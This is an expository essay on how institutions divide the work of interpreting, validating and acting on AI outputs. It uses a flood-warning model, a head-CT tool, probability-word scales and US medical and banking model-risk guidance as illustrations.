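# Responsibility for interpreting, validating and acting on AI outputs in institutional decisions

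## The three tasks and the people who perform them

Hospitals, banks, police forces and government agencies now make many decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). A model produces an output about one case, such as a fraud score for a payment, a ranking of job applicants, a possible match between two faces or a forecast that a river will flood. People then have to interpret the output (say what it means), validate it (establish whether it is good enough to rely on) and act on it (decide what to do). One person in a small office may do all three tasks in a minute, but in a large institution they fall to people in different buildings or organisations, and each can easily assume that someone else has done the checking.

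*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British Standards Institution (BSI) edition of the field's international vocabulary, defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs "such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans have set. This definition covers only the machine. A patient or benefit claimant deals with a larger AI-enabled decision system, which includes the model and the people, rules and procedures that turn its outputs into decisions.

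Canada's federal government also regulates a wide range of systems. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that assist or replace human judgment in a decision that can affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. This includes a system that produces a score or summary for an officer to read before making the final decision. The directive does not cover spam filters. It also excludes software that limits a programme to people aged 18 and over where the regulations plainly set that age, because applying the limit requires no judgment.

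A description of an AI system that leaves out the people who use it can hide what the system does. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using HART, a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. The briefing relies on observers' remarks and gives no rate of agreement, so it cannot show how often officers deferred when they should not have. But it does show why neither the software's specification nor the officers' formal powers would be enough to describe how Durham made these decisions.

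### Interpretation, validation and action

Interpretation is stating what an output means for the case at hand, including its uncertainty and limits. Action is the decision someone makes based on the output, including a decision to do nothing.

Validation needs splitting, because people use the word for two quite different jobs. System validation is testing whether a system is reliable enough for a given use in a given place, before and during use. The US standards agency NIST, in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide that the agency is now revising, borrows its definition from the quality-management standard ISO 9000. On that definition, as NIST gives it, validation takes objective evidence that the requirements for "a specific intended use or application" have been met. The word "specific" matters: a tool that passed in one hospital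 has not thereby passed in the next. A case check is much smaller. One person reviews one output before anyone acts on it. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", on which they tune a model while building it. That is neither of these jobs.)

A hospital example shows how the four kinds of work can be separated. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage, or fresh bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score, and a radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the flags and decides on treatment. Suppose one part of this arrangement goes wrong at a time.

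*Interpretation fails.* A properly tested tool gives a low score, and the radiologist checks the scan and correctly agrees that there is no bleeding. The emergency doctor takes "no haemorrhage" to mean "nothing wrong" and sends the patient home, which would be right if the patient were healthy. But the patient has a blocked artery, which the tool was never built to find.

*System validation fails.* The hospital bought the tool based on tests done elsewhere, but the tool misses small bleeds on the hospital's older scanner. Tonight it misses one. The radiologist knows what a low score means, looks at the scan anyway, sees the bleed and calls the surgeon. This patient does well, but the hospital is still relying on a tool it should not use, and no one would notice the failure from this patient's record without comparing many such records.

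*The case check fails.* The hospital has tested the tool properly on its own scanner and knows that it misses a small share of bleeds. Everyone understands that a patient with a low score may still have a bleed, so the rules require a radiologist to look at the scan. On a busy night, the radiologist signs without opening a scan on which the tool has missed a bleed. The ward then follows the correct procedure for a patient with a clear scan.

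*Action fails.* The tool flags a bleed, and the radiologist confirms it in an accurate report. The report then sits in a queue until morning because nobody on the night shift has the authority to call in the surgical team.

The remedies differ too, since retesting the tool would not move the report out of the queue, and a new rota for surgeons would not stop the doctor from misreading the score. Investigators who checked only whether "the AI" was wrong would find a model error in two of the four stories, and in one of those two the patient was not harmed.

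### Technical experts, local experts and decision-makers

A technical expert knows how the model was built, tested and maintained. A local expert knows the place, population, profession or case to which the output applies. Local experts can be just as scientific as technical experts. A radiologist with fifteen years of training is a local expert here because they know about heads and scans rather than the model. A decision-maker is the person or body with formal authority to act. In the hospital, that might be the clinician who orders treatment or, for a different decision, the committee that can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients.

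Official lists of roles are longer. NIST's *Appendix A*, which accompanies its framework, has separate entries for developers, those who test and validate, domain experts, operators, and managers with legal authority over the organisation. Several of these include interpretation. Developers have "model building and interpretation tasks", domain experts interpret outputs to support the testing teams, and operators include users who "interpret or incorporate" the system's outputs. The entries do not specify who tells the emergency doctor what a low score means.

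Sources differ on whether to emphasise shared or assigned responsibility. NIST says that determining whether AI is an appropriate tool for a given purpose, and how to use it responsibly, is the "joint responsibility of all AI actors". Gaube and colleagues hold that human oversight, the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risk of harm, "does not arise incidentally", and that an organisation has to designate people, train them and place them in its structure. (The law has its own definitions of human oversight, and Gaube and colleagues sort it into layers.) The two positions are compatible, since everyone can share a general duty while named people carry particular ones. But a joint duty is not enough on its own, because if all staff are equally bound to notice that the scanner is too old for the tool, no one in particular has failed when nobody notices.

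One person can also hold several roles. A radiologist can use a tool to read a scan, override it when it is wrong and report a run of odd results to the people who maintain it. Combining roles saves time and keeps knowledge with one person, but it makes that person's checks somewhat less independent. NIST recommends, as best practice, separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it, presumably because few people are good at finding faults in what they have made or come to depend on.

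One role can also be spread over several organisations. The supplier's engineers know what data they trained the CT tool on, and the hospital's technicians know how they connected it to the scanner, so neither group has all the technical expertise. Expertise also does not give people the authority to decide. When the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS recounts that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

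### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In ordinary speech, people use these words almost interchangeably. The differences matter once something has gone wrong, and the easiest way to see them is to ask when each duty arises and to whom a person owes it.

Responsibility is the duty to perform a task, and an organisation assigns it in advance. A hospital's clinical safety officer, for example, may be responsible for monitoring an AI tool for drift, a gradual change in its performance, even when nothing has gone wrong.

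Accountability comes afterwards. In the standard account, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Bovens treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor may be an official or a whole agency, and the forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or even a journalist. The relation counts as accountability only if the actor is obliged, formally or informally, to explain and justify their own conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

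Bovens deliberately defines accountability more narrowly than everyday usage does. A hospital that posts the tool's error rates on its website is transparent, but he would not call that accountability, because no particular forum has to read the figures or question anyone about them. He also distinguishes accountability from participation, such as inviting patients to comment before the hospital buys the tool, because participation happens in advance and involves no justification or judgement.

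Scholars disagree about the last condition. Some consider reporting, justification and debate sufficient. Bovens sides with those who require that sanctions be possible, arguing that otherwise an account is merely information that someone chose to give. He then softens "sanctions" to "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anybody but are still often effective at getting redress. Consequences can include fines, criminal penalties, a minister's resignation or bad publicity, and they need not follow in every case. Although accounting looks backward, people who expect it adjust their behaviour in advance, so a forum can influence a radiologist's habits years before any hearing.

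Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear punishment for it. It overlaps with accountability when the forum is a court, but elsewhere the two can differ widely. Bovens reported in 2007 that most European countries exempted all public bodies from criminal liability. A ministry could therefore face a hostile parliamentary inquiry over a failure for which no prosecutor could charge it. Responsibility and accountability do not always go together either. An engineer may have a duty to retest a model every quarter even if nobody ever asks for the results. A minister answers to parliament for the conduct of officials whose work the minister never saw.

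Assigning responsibility in advance makes accountability easier later. So many officials may handle a policy that outside investigators looking into a bad decision struggle to tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. If there is a record of who was meant to interpret the output, who was meant to test it and who was meant to decide, investigators know whom to question first, although the record will not settle who was at fault.

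### What a shared standard could be

When people say that this division of work needs a shared standard, they may be asking for any of several different things.

Organisations may want common definitions. BSI's international vocabulary is a standard whose stated scope is to establish terminology and describe concepts. It treats prediction, decision and action under separate headings, which helps two organisations notice when they are talking about different steps. Bovens points out, however, that French, German, Spanish, Dutch, Portuguese and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility" as English does. This is awkward for any standard meant to work across Europe.

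Or they may want minimum competences, which set what someone must know before interpreting, testing or acting on an output. The argument for them is that people's knowledge varies widely. NIST describes the end users of AI systems as ranging from AI experts to people using the technology for the first time.

Organisations could also use a common form to assign roles. Gaube and colleagues offer one that records the task, the AI system and its known failure modes, the people involved, and what each overseer must do and has the authority to stop. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that neither of two formally designated overseers would take responsibility. That is decent evidence that the form helps people find gaps on paper, but it doesn't show whether organisations that use it make fewer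 mistakes.

The most demanding meaning is a technical standard that the law recognises, so that following it helps an organisation show that it meets a legal requirement. A vocabulary is quite different, and BSI warns in its own edition that compliance with a British Standard cannot confer immunity from legal obligations. The recognised standards for the EU's AI Act have been slow to arrive. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), was still issuing practical recommendations to fill the gap while a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was in development.

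Institutions most need a standard when the supplier, the user and the local office are separate bodies. Within one organisation, a manager can settle confusion about who checks what, but separate organisations may have no common manager. NIST warns that an outside supplier's technology may be opaque, and that the supplier's tolerance for risk may not match that of the organisation using the technology. It also advises organisations to define key terms in their policies, and cautions that unclear responsibilities and chains of command limit how well risk can be managed.

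The problem is older than AI. In April 1997 the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, and forced 50,000 people from their homes. The National Weather Service had predicted a peak of 49 feet for weeks, but the river reached 54, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007). The service raised its forecast to 50 feet on 14 April, 52 on the 17th and 54 on the 18th. The National Academies note that these forecasts described uncertainty only in general words, without numbers. In its own survey of the event, the service recorded that it had not staffed the local emergency operations centres at Wahpeton, Grand Forks and East Grand Forks, so they had no forecasters on hand.

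Some residents blamed the forecast, which was too low. But a town that takes 49 feet as the maximum prepares differently from one that takes it as the middle of a range. Morss and Wahl (2007), in *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction*, therefore distinguish between making the forecast, communicating its meaning and uncertainty, and being responsible for its use in decisions. A review of the disaster, *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, follows the chain from data collection through forecasting and dissemination to decision and action, and identifies breakdowns at every stage and in the links between them. Requiring every forecast to include a range would have given the towns some idea of how wrong the number might be, though it would not have corrected the number.

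### A flood-warning example

In a hypothetical region with its own flood model, modellers run the model and know how it works. District river officers know local conditions, such as which culvert clogs and which bank slumped last winter. A civil protection director can order evacuations. The modellers, officers and director work for separate bodies.

Each day, the model either flags a district to warn of a flood there that day or leaves it unflagged. A district-day is one district on one day, and the season has 1,000 district-days. "Dry" means that no flood occurs, even if it rains heavily.

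| What happened | District-days | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 20 | 18 |
| Dry | 980 | 49 |

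## Interpreting an output

In the flood example, the modellers tell a river officer at the start of the day only whether the model has flagged the district. The director cannot do much with that. Before anyone can weigh an evacuation, someone has to explain what the model predicted, how often its flags are right and which situations nobody has tested it on. The arithmetic is easy, but the explanation is hard to put together because the modellers, the officer and the director each have only some of the information.

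### What the model predicted

A flag means "flood in this district today", and the modellers had to define each of those words. Suppose they built the model from river-gauge records and counted as a flood any day on which the river rose above its bank. The director is worried about water in houses, which often coincides with a high river but not always. A river can spill into an empty meadow, and a clogged culvert can flood a street while the gauge stays low. The flag also covers a whole district, so it isn't a warning about any particular house, and it covers only one day, so the lack of a flag on Monday isn't a forecast for Tuesday.

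Other fields have the same problem. A model that scores payments for fraud has often learned from cases that investigators labelled as fraud, so its score predicts whether a payment would get that label. Any fraud the investigators missed is recorded as legitimate. Only the people who assembled the records know what they counted, and it takes someone who knows the district, or the payments, to tell whether the difference between the records and what happened matters in a particular case.

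### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of floods that the model flags. Last season it flagged 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of dry district-days that it flags, which was 49 of 980, or 5%. Someone who hears "90%" may well mistakenly conclude that a flag means a 90% chance of flooding.

It doesn't. The figure the director needs is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that turn out to be right. The model raised 18 + 49 = 67 flags, and 18 of those district-days flooded, so a flag is right about 27% of the time. Nearly three flags in four are false. The reason is that dry district-days outnumber floods by 49 to 1, and 5% of a very large group is more than 90% of a very small one. (Weather forecasters also use a "false alarm ratio", the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 49 of 67, or 73%. It is one word away from the 5% figure, and people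 mix them up.)

In general, if *p* is the share of district-days with floods, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

positive predictive value = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

Under the formula, predictive value depends on how common floods are, so a supplier cannot quote one value for every customer. Suppose a drier region buys the same model and has 20 floods in 4,000 district-days. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the model flags 18 floods and 199 dry district-days, so a flag is right about 8% of the time. In a wet region with 100 floods in 1,000 district-days, it flags 90 floods and 45 dry district-days, so a flag is right two-thirds of the time. In practice, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate may also change when a model is used in a different region.

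A flag that is right 27% of the time can still be useful. Without the model, the director would put the chance of a flood at 2%, so a flag raises it about thirteenfold. There were 2 floods on the 933 unflagged district-days, or about 0.2%. The director has to judge whether a 27% chance of a flood is enough to move people out of their homes, given the burden of an evacuation and the damage a flood would do.

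Overall accuracy is misleading here. The model was right on 949 of 1,000 district-days (94.9%), but a model that never flagged anything would have been right on 98%.

All of these figures come from a single season. If the district-days were independent, a standard 95% interval would run from roughly 18% to 39% for the predictive value and from about 70% to 97% for the sensitivity. But one storm can flood several districts at once, so the district-days are not independent and the true uncertainty is wider. When the modellers report the predictive value to the director, they should probably say nothing more precise than "about a quarter, based on one season".

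### Calibration

Many models that output a yes or a no first compute a number and raise a flag when it passes a threshold. Suppose the flood model does this on a scale from 0 to 1. When the score is 0.8, the actual chance may be far from 80%.

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. For example, floods should occur on about 30% of the days to which it gives a 30% chance. Suppose that 20 of the 67 flagged district-days had scores of about 0.8, and that 8 of those 20 flooded. The observed frequency is 40%, so anyone who reads the score as a probability will think flooding is twice as likely as it is. The modellers can correct for this by publishing a conversion from scores to observed frequencies, though one based on only 20 cases would be imprecise.

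The badly calibrated score still contains information. Floods occurred on 10 of the other 47 flagged district-days, or 21%. An officer who passes on only the word "flagged" therefore leaves out whether the chance of a flood was 40% or 21%.

A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. A forecaster who gave every district a 2% chance of flooding every day would have been perfectly calibrated over this season, but would not have shown which districts or days were at higher risk. A model can also be well calibrated across a whole region while its scores are too high in the hills and too low in the valley, because the errors cancel out. The valley officer needs calibration figures for the valley, if there are enough floods there to calculate them.

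### What gets lost on the way to the director

Suppose the modellers send out "0.8, flagged". The officer, who has never seen the conversion table, reads this as an 80% chance and tells the director's office that a flood is likely. An assistant there remembers that the model catches 90% of floods and adds that it is "90% accurate". The director now thinks a flood is nearly certain, although the chance is 40% based on the record. Nobody lied or made up a number. The officer also knows that the culvert by the school is half blocked, but the director never learns this because the model has no data on culverts and the reporting form has no box for them.

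An officer who has seen three false flags in a row may also relay the fourth less urgently. But if 73% of flags are false, three in a row will be false about 39% of the time, even when the model is working as it did last season.

A fuller message needs contributions from everyone:

| Part of the statement | In the flood example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision at stake | Whether to empty the school before dark | Director |
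| What the model predicted | River above its bank somewhere in the district today | Modellers |
| How often such a flag is right | 8 of 20 at this score; 18 of 67 for all flags | Modellers, using floods that officers confirmed |
| How many floods it misses | 2 of 20 last season | Modellers, using the same records |
| What nobody has tested | Clogged culverts, dam releases, districts new to the system | Modellers, with additions from officers |
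| What is unusual today | School culvert half blocked; an upstream gauge silent since midnight | Officer for the culvert, modellers for the gauge |

The director comes first in the table because the others cannot tell which details matter until they know the decision. The officer's message might then read: "The model has flagged us with a score near 0.8. Last season, 8 of 20 flags like this were right. The model doesn't account for culverts, and the one by the school is half blocked, so the school could flood even if the river stays in its banks." This takes perhaps twenty seconds to read aloud, and most of it can be written before the season starts because only the score and the local news change from day to day.

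The modellers have the largest share of the work, but they may belong to another organisation and have little reason to do it. The EU's AI Act will eventually require suppliers of high-risk systems to make outputs interpretable to the organisations that use them.

### Putting probabilities into words

People who pass on a forecast often replace its probability with a word. Two institutions have tried to standardize what these words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses a scale from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The US intelligence agencies use a scale from *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

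| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

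An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the ICD 203 scale used by intelligence analysts, but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale used by climate scientists. The IPCC's terms also overlap, because "likely" extends up to certainty and so includes "very likely", while the ICD 203 bands meet without overlapping. A flood flag with a 27% chance of being right is "unlikely" on both scales. An officer could therefore apply either standard correctly and report that a flood is unlikely, and the director would not learn that the danger is thirteen times its usual level.

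Both standards separate likelihood from confidence, which concerns the evidence behind a judgement. The distinction is sensible, because a 27% likelihood based on twenty seasons deserves more confidence than the same likelihood based on one. Mastrandrea and colleagues rate confidence on five levels, based on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts, and warn readers not to treat it as a probability. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

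The rule of using two separate sentences has not worked very well. In a paper that reviews the practice up to 2019, National Intelligence University (2024) describes senior readers who could not tell what confidence levels meant, and agencies that defined them differently. Part of the problem is the idea itself, because likelihood and confidence are judged from the same facts. In the paper's example, an analyst says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then reports low confidence in that judgement, which makes no sense. *Confident, likely, or both* also records criticism that the IPCC's scales were applied inconsistently in its Fifth Assessment Report.

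Publishing a scale of probability terms does not get readers to use it. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which adapted the IPCC scale for its own work, reviewed experiments on how readers interpret the terms in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. The numbers readers assigned to the IPCC terms matched the official ranges poorly, and giving them the conversion table helped only slightly. They tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

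Health research shows that people can greatly overestimate risks described in words. In an experiment reviewed in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, 120 patients taking statins estimated the chance of side effects. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34.2% on average, against 8.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Another review, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled similar studies and found an average estimate of 10% for "rare", with wide variation within and between studies.

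Professionals can also misread words for probability. In the Scottish study *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. The sample is small, and avalanches are a special case, because a 10% chance of setting one off may feel high to somebody standing on the slope. But flood officers also deal with rare and dangerous events, so they may interpret "likely" in a similar way.

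Severity can distort the sender's choice of words as well. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, weather forecasters in Southeast Asia received a numerical likelihood for some impact of heavy rain and chose a cell in a warning matrix of likelihood against severity. The severity of the impact affected the likelihood category they chose, even though they had the number. A director who receives "high likelihood" from such a forecaster cannot be sure how much of the "high" reflects the severity of the damage.

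Senior readers may also infer a lower probability than the analysts meant. In an early CIA survey, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers gave the probabilities they attached to various expressions. They agreed fairly well about "likely" and "probable" and hardly at all about "possible", and the policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than the analysts did. Both groups were answering a questionnaire, so this is only indirect evidence about decisions, but a director may likewise underestimate the probability a modeller meant to convey in a warning.

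The simplest remedy is to put the number next to the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways of doing this with 924 participants and the ICD 203 scale. Some participants saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click through to a table or hover over the word, and a control group got no numbers. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. With them, readers' interpretations agreed with the standard 66% of the time, against 32% in the control group. This format still failed about a third of the time, but it takes very little effort to use.

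The words used to express a probability also affect how people interpret it. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) compared phrases like "unlikely" with phrases like "a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In the first, 301 UK residents read all the phrases as meaning a chance of roughly 15 to 19%. But when they completed a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 21% of those who read "a small possibility". In the second experiment, 48% thought that a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

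The participants were members of the public reading mostly about climate. One experiment found no difference in concern between the phrases, but in another, people who read a temperature projection reported more concern about climate change when the phrase pointed towards the outcome rather than away from it. In an earlier study that Juanchich and colleagues cite, people playing a computer game were less likely to evacuate when the game described a landslide as "unlikely" than when it gave the same risk as "a small probability". A plain numerical range, 10–33%, also turned readers' attention towards the event happening. So for the flood flag, "about a 27% chance of flooding" is better than "flooding is unlikely", even though both standards permit the second.

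A former intelligence analyst writing in The Cipher Brief calls the ICD 203 probability scale restrictive and cumbersome, and reports that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used it. The complaint is fair when an analyst has to produce a probability from judgement alone. It is much weaker for a flood model that has already issued a season of flags, because someone can count how many were correct.

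### When a clinician can check the basis

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the basis for software's recommendations can affect whether that software is regulated as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software, but Congress excluded software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding FDA guidance dated 29 January, interprets these criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines, and must support a health professional's decisions or make recommendations to them. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they rely primarily on their own judgement.

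For this last criterion, FDA recommends that the maker state the intended use, users and patients, and list the inputs. The maker should also explain in plain language how the method works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies, so that a doctor can assess whether those data represent their own patients. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts and unknowns, including missing or corrupted data. The director needs similar information from the modellers, including about the gauge that sent no data.

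The test depends heavily on how much time the clinician has. FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to review anything and urgency worsens automation bias (accepting an automated output too readily). The period a prediction covers can therefore change the software's legal status. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against certain software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from familiar measurements. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA oversight. By this reasoning, a director with two hours to order an evacuation could not properly review the flood model either, and would have to study its record before the flood season.

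Software that analyses a medical image, such as a tool that reads head CT scans, is a device however well its output is explained. Software that doesn't meet the criterion can still be marketed, but it is subject to device regulation. The criterion concerns what the maker intends and provides. FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but a product can meet the criterion without evidence that busy doctors read the material or use it to catch errors.

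In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including ones that hold open-ended conversations with patients. In it, the FDA acknowledges that some users might not be able to spot incorrect outputs and may be harmed by relying on them, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

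Many systems now attach an explanation to each output, such as a heat map over the part of an X-ray that influenced the result or a list of the factors that raised a score. Experiments have found only limited evidence that these explanations help people see when the model is wrong, as intended.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when accompanied by heat maps. Predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that leaned towards pneumonia in older patients, cut accuracy by 11.3 points. When heat maps that could have exposed the bias were added, accuracy was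 still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the difference between these two results was small enough to be chance. The findings may not carry over fully to the bedside, where doctors have more information but also more tasks to manage.

Explanations can make wrong outputs more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. They were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations when these came with explanations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

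The more hopeful evidence comes from tasks in which an explanation makes the answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. On hard mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation let them find a mistake much faster than they could solve the maze themselves. On easy mazes, explanations made little difference. However, a diagnosis is usually harder to check than a path through a maze.

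These results are consistent with each other if an explanation's usefulness depends on whether the user can check it against something other than the model. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but a doctor still has to work out whether those parts were relevant. The river officer can do nothing with the flood model's explanation that soil moisture added 0.3 to the score, but if the explanation is that the upstream gauge rose two metres overnight, the officer can phone someone who lives beside the gauge and ask.

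## Validating the system before and during use

A phone call to someone who lives beside a gauge can settle whether to believe a single flag, but the director needs system validation to decide whether the region should be using this flood model at all. That validation has to happen both before the model goes into use and while people rely on it.

Validation is most developed in banking. Banks use models to grant loans, value securities and decide how much capital to hold, and a bad model can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), set out how banks should test their models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the same regulators, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced it with the shorter *Revised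 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The main parts of a validation are the same in both.

### What a validation includes

One part of validation is a review of conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design suits the model's purpose. The reviewer reads the documentation, asks why the developers chose these inputs and assumptions, and checks whether their data resemble the cases the institution will see. For the flood model, a reviewer would ask why it has no input for culverts or dam releases, and whether the gauge records include winters as wet as recent ones.

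A review of a model's design needs local experts as well as technical ones. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its inputs included antibiotic treatment. But doctors usually start antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this input among the possible reasons for the model's poor results in later tests. A statistician who had never worked on a ward could easily miss this problem when reviewing the design.

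Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. The count of 18 floods caught out of the season's 20 is a simple example. Banks also do back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The comparison covers the same span of time as the forecast, so a flag for a flood today should not count as a success if the flood comes on a later day. The 2011 guidance warns that good results on data set aside during development are no substitute for back-testing.

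Someone has to record the outcomes of cases the model did not flag. If river officers visit only flagged districts, they will not find the floods the model missed, and it will seem to catch every flood.

Monitoring means continuing the comparison after the model goes into use, because rivers, customers and equipment change. A rise in false flags can be an early sign of such a change. Suppose that next season the model flags 20 of the first 200 dry district-days, when the old rate of 5% would have given about 10. If the days were independent, chance alone would produce a count that high less than 1% of the time, so somebody should find out whether a gauge has slipped or the modellers have changed something. A fall in the share of floods caught would take much longer to notice, because floods are rare. In 2011 the regulators also wanted banks to study overrides, cases where staff set an output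 aside. Frequent overrides, or staff decisions that were consistently better than the model's, probably meant that the model needed rebuilding.

A model needs a fresh review when it is put to a new use, even if nobody has changed the model. Suppose the roads agency wants to use the flags to decide when to close an underpass. The underpass floods when the drains back up, which can happen while the river stays within its banks, so last season's record is almost no evidence of how well the flags would work there. According to the Federal Reserve's 2026 text, a bank's model can be sound and produce accurate outputs but still be very risky if people misapply it. A model's use can also change without anyone deciding to change it, as when a bank's customers start behaving differently and the bank keeps scoring them with the same lending model.

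Validation should normally come before first use, but sometimes there is no time. Both texts allow a bank to go ahead if it tells users what hasn't been tested and either limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. A region that received its flood model a week before the rains could use the model's flags to send officers to check, but wait for a season's results before using them to evacuate a school.

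### Effective challenge

A test changes nothing if the tester is afraid to fail the model, doesn't understand it, or is ignored. Regulators call a review that avoids these problems "effective challenge", which they defined in 2011 as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They said it depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

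Reviewers have better incentives when they did not build the model, do not use it and gain nothing from its approval. The regulators also suggested tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. Competence means enough technical skill to analyze the model in detail and familiarity with the business that uses it. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and support from senior managers. To check for influence, the 2011 guidance suggests looking for cases in which a bank changed a model, or stopped some use of it, because of a validation.

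In the flood region, nobody yet meets all three conditions. The modellers understand the model but would be judging their own work. The officers see its failures but may not be able to tell whether the model or a gauge is at fault. The director can stop using the model but can't examine it. A hydrologist from another region's flood service might meet all three, if the director agreed in writing beforehand to restrict the model's use should it fail.

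Users see the outputs every day, but they can't be relied on alone to challenge them. The regulators valued users' complaints but thought them one-sided, because people are less likely to dispute a result that benefits them. A lending manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans will complain if the model turns away good customers, but may say nothing if it accepts bad ones. A river officer will remember a false alarm that kept them up at night, but may not remember a flood in an empty meadow that the system missed.

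Before 2011, many banks did little to challenge their models independently. According to *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, banks had a handful of validators, traders often controlled the models they used, and the subject did not usually reach the board. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, blames part of the 2008 losses on models that nobody had independently challenged. Both accounts are plausible, but neither separates the effect of weak validation from the other failures in the crisis.

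### What changed in April 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, enough independence to stay objective, standing and influence |
| Who should validate | Generally people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Left open; quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure |
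| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its data and how often it changes |
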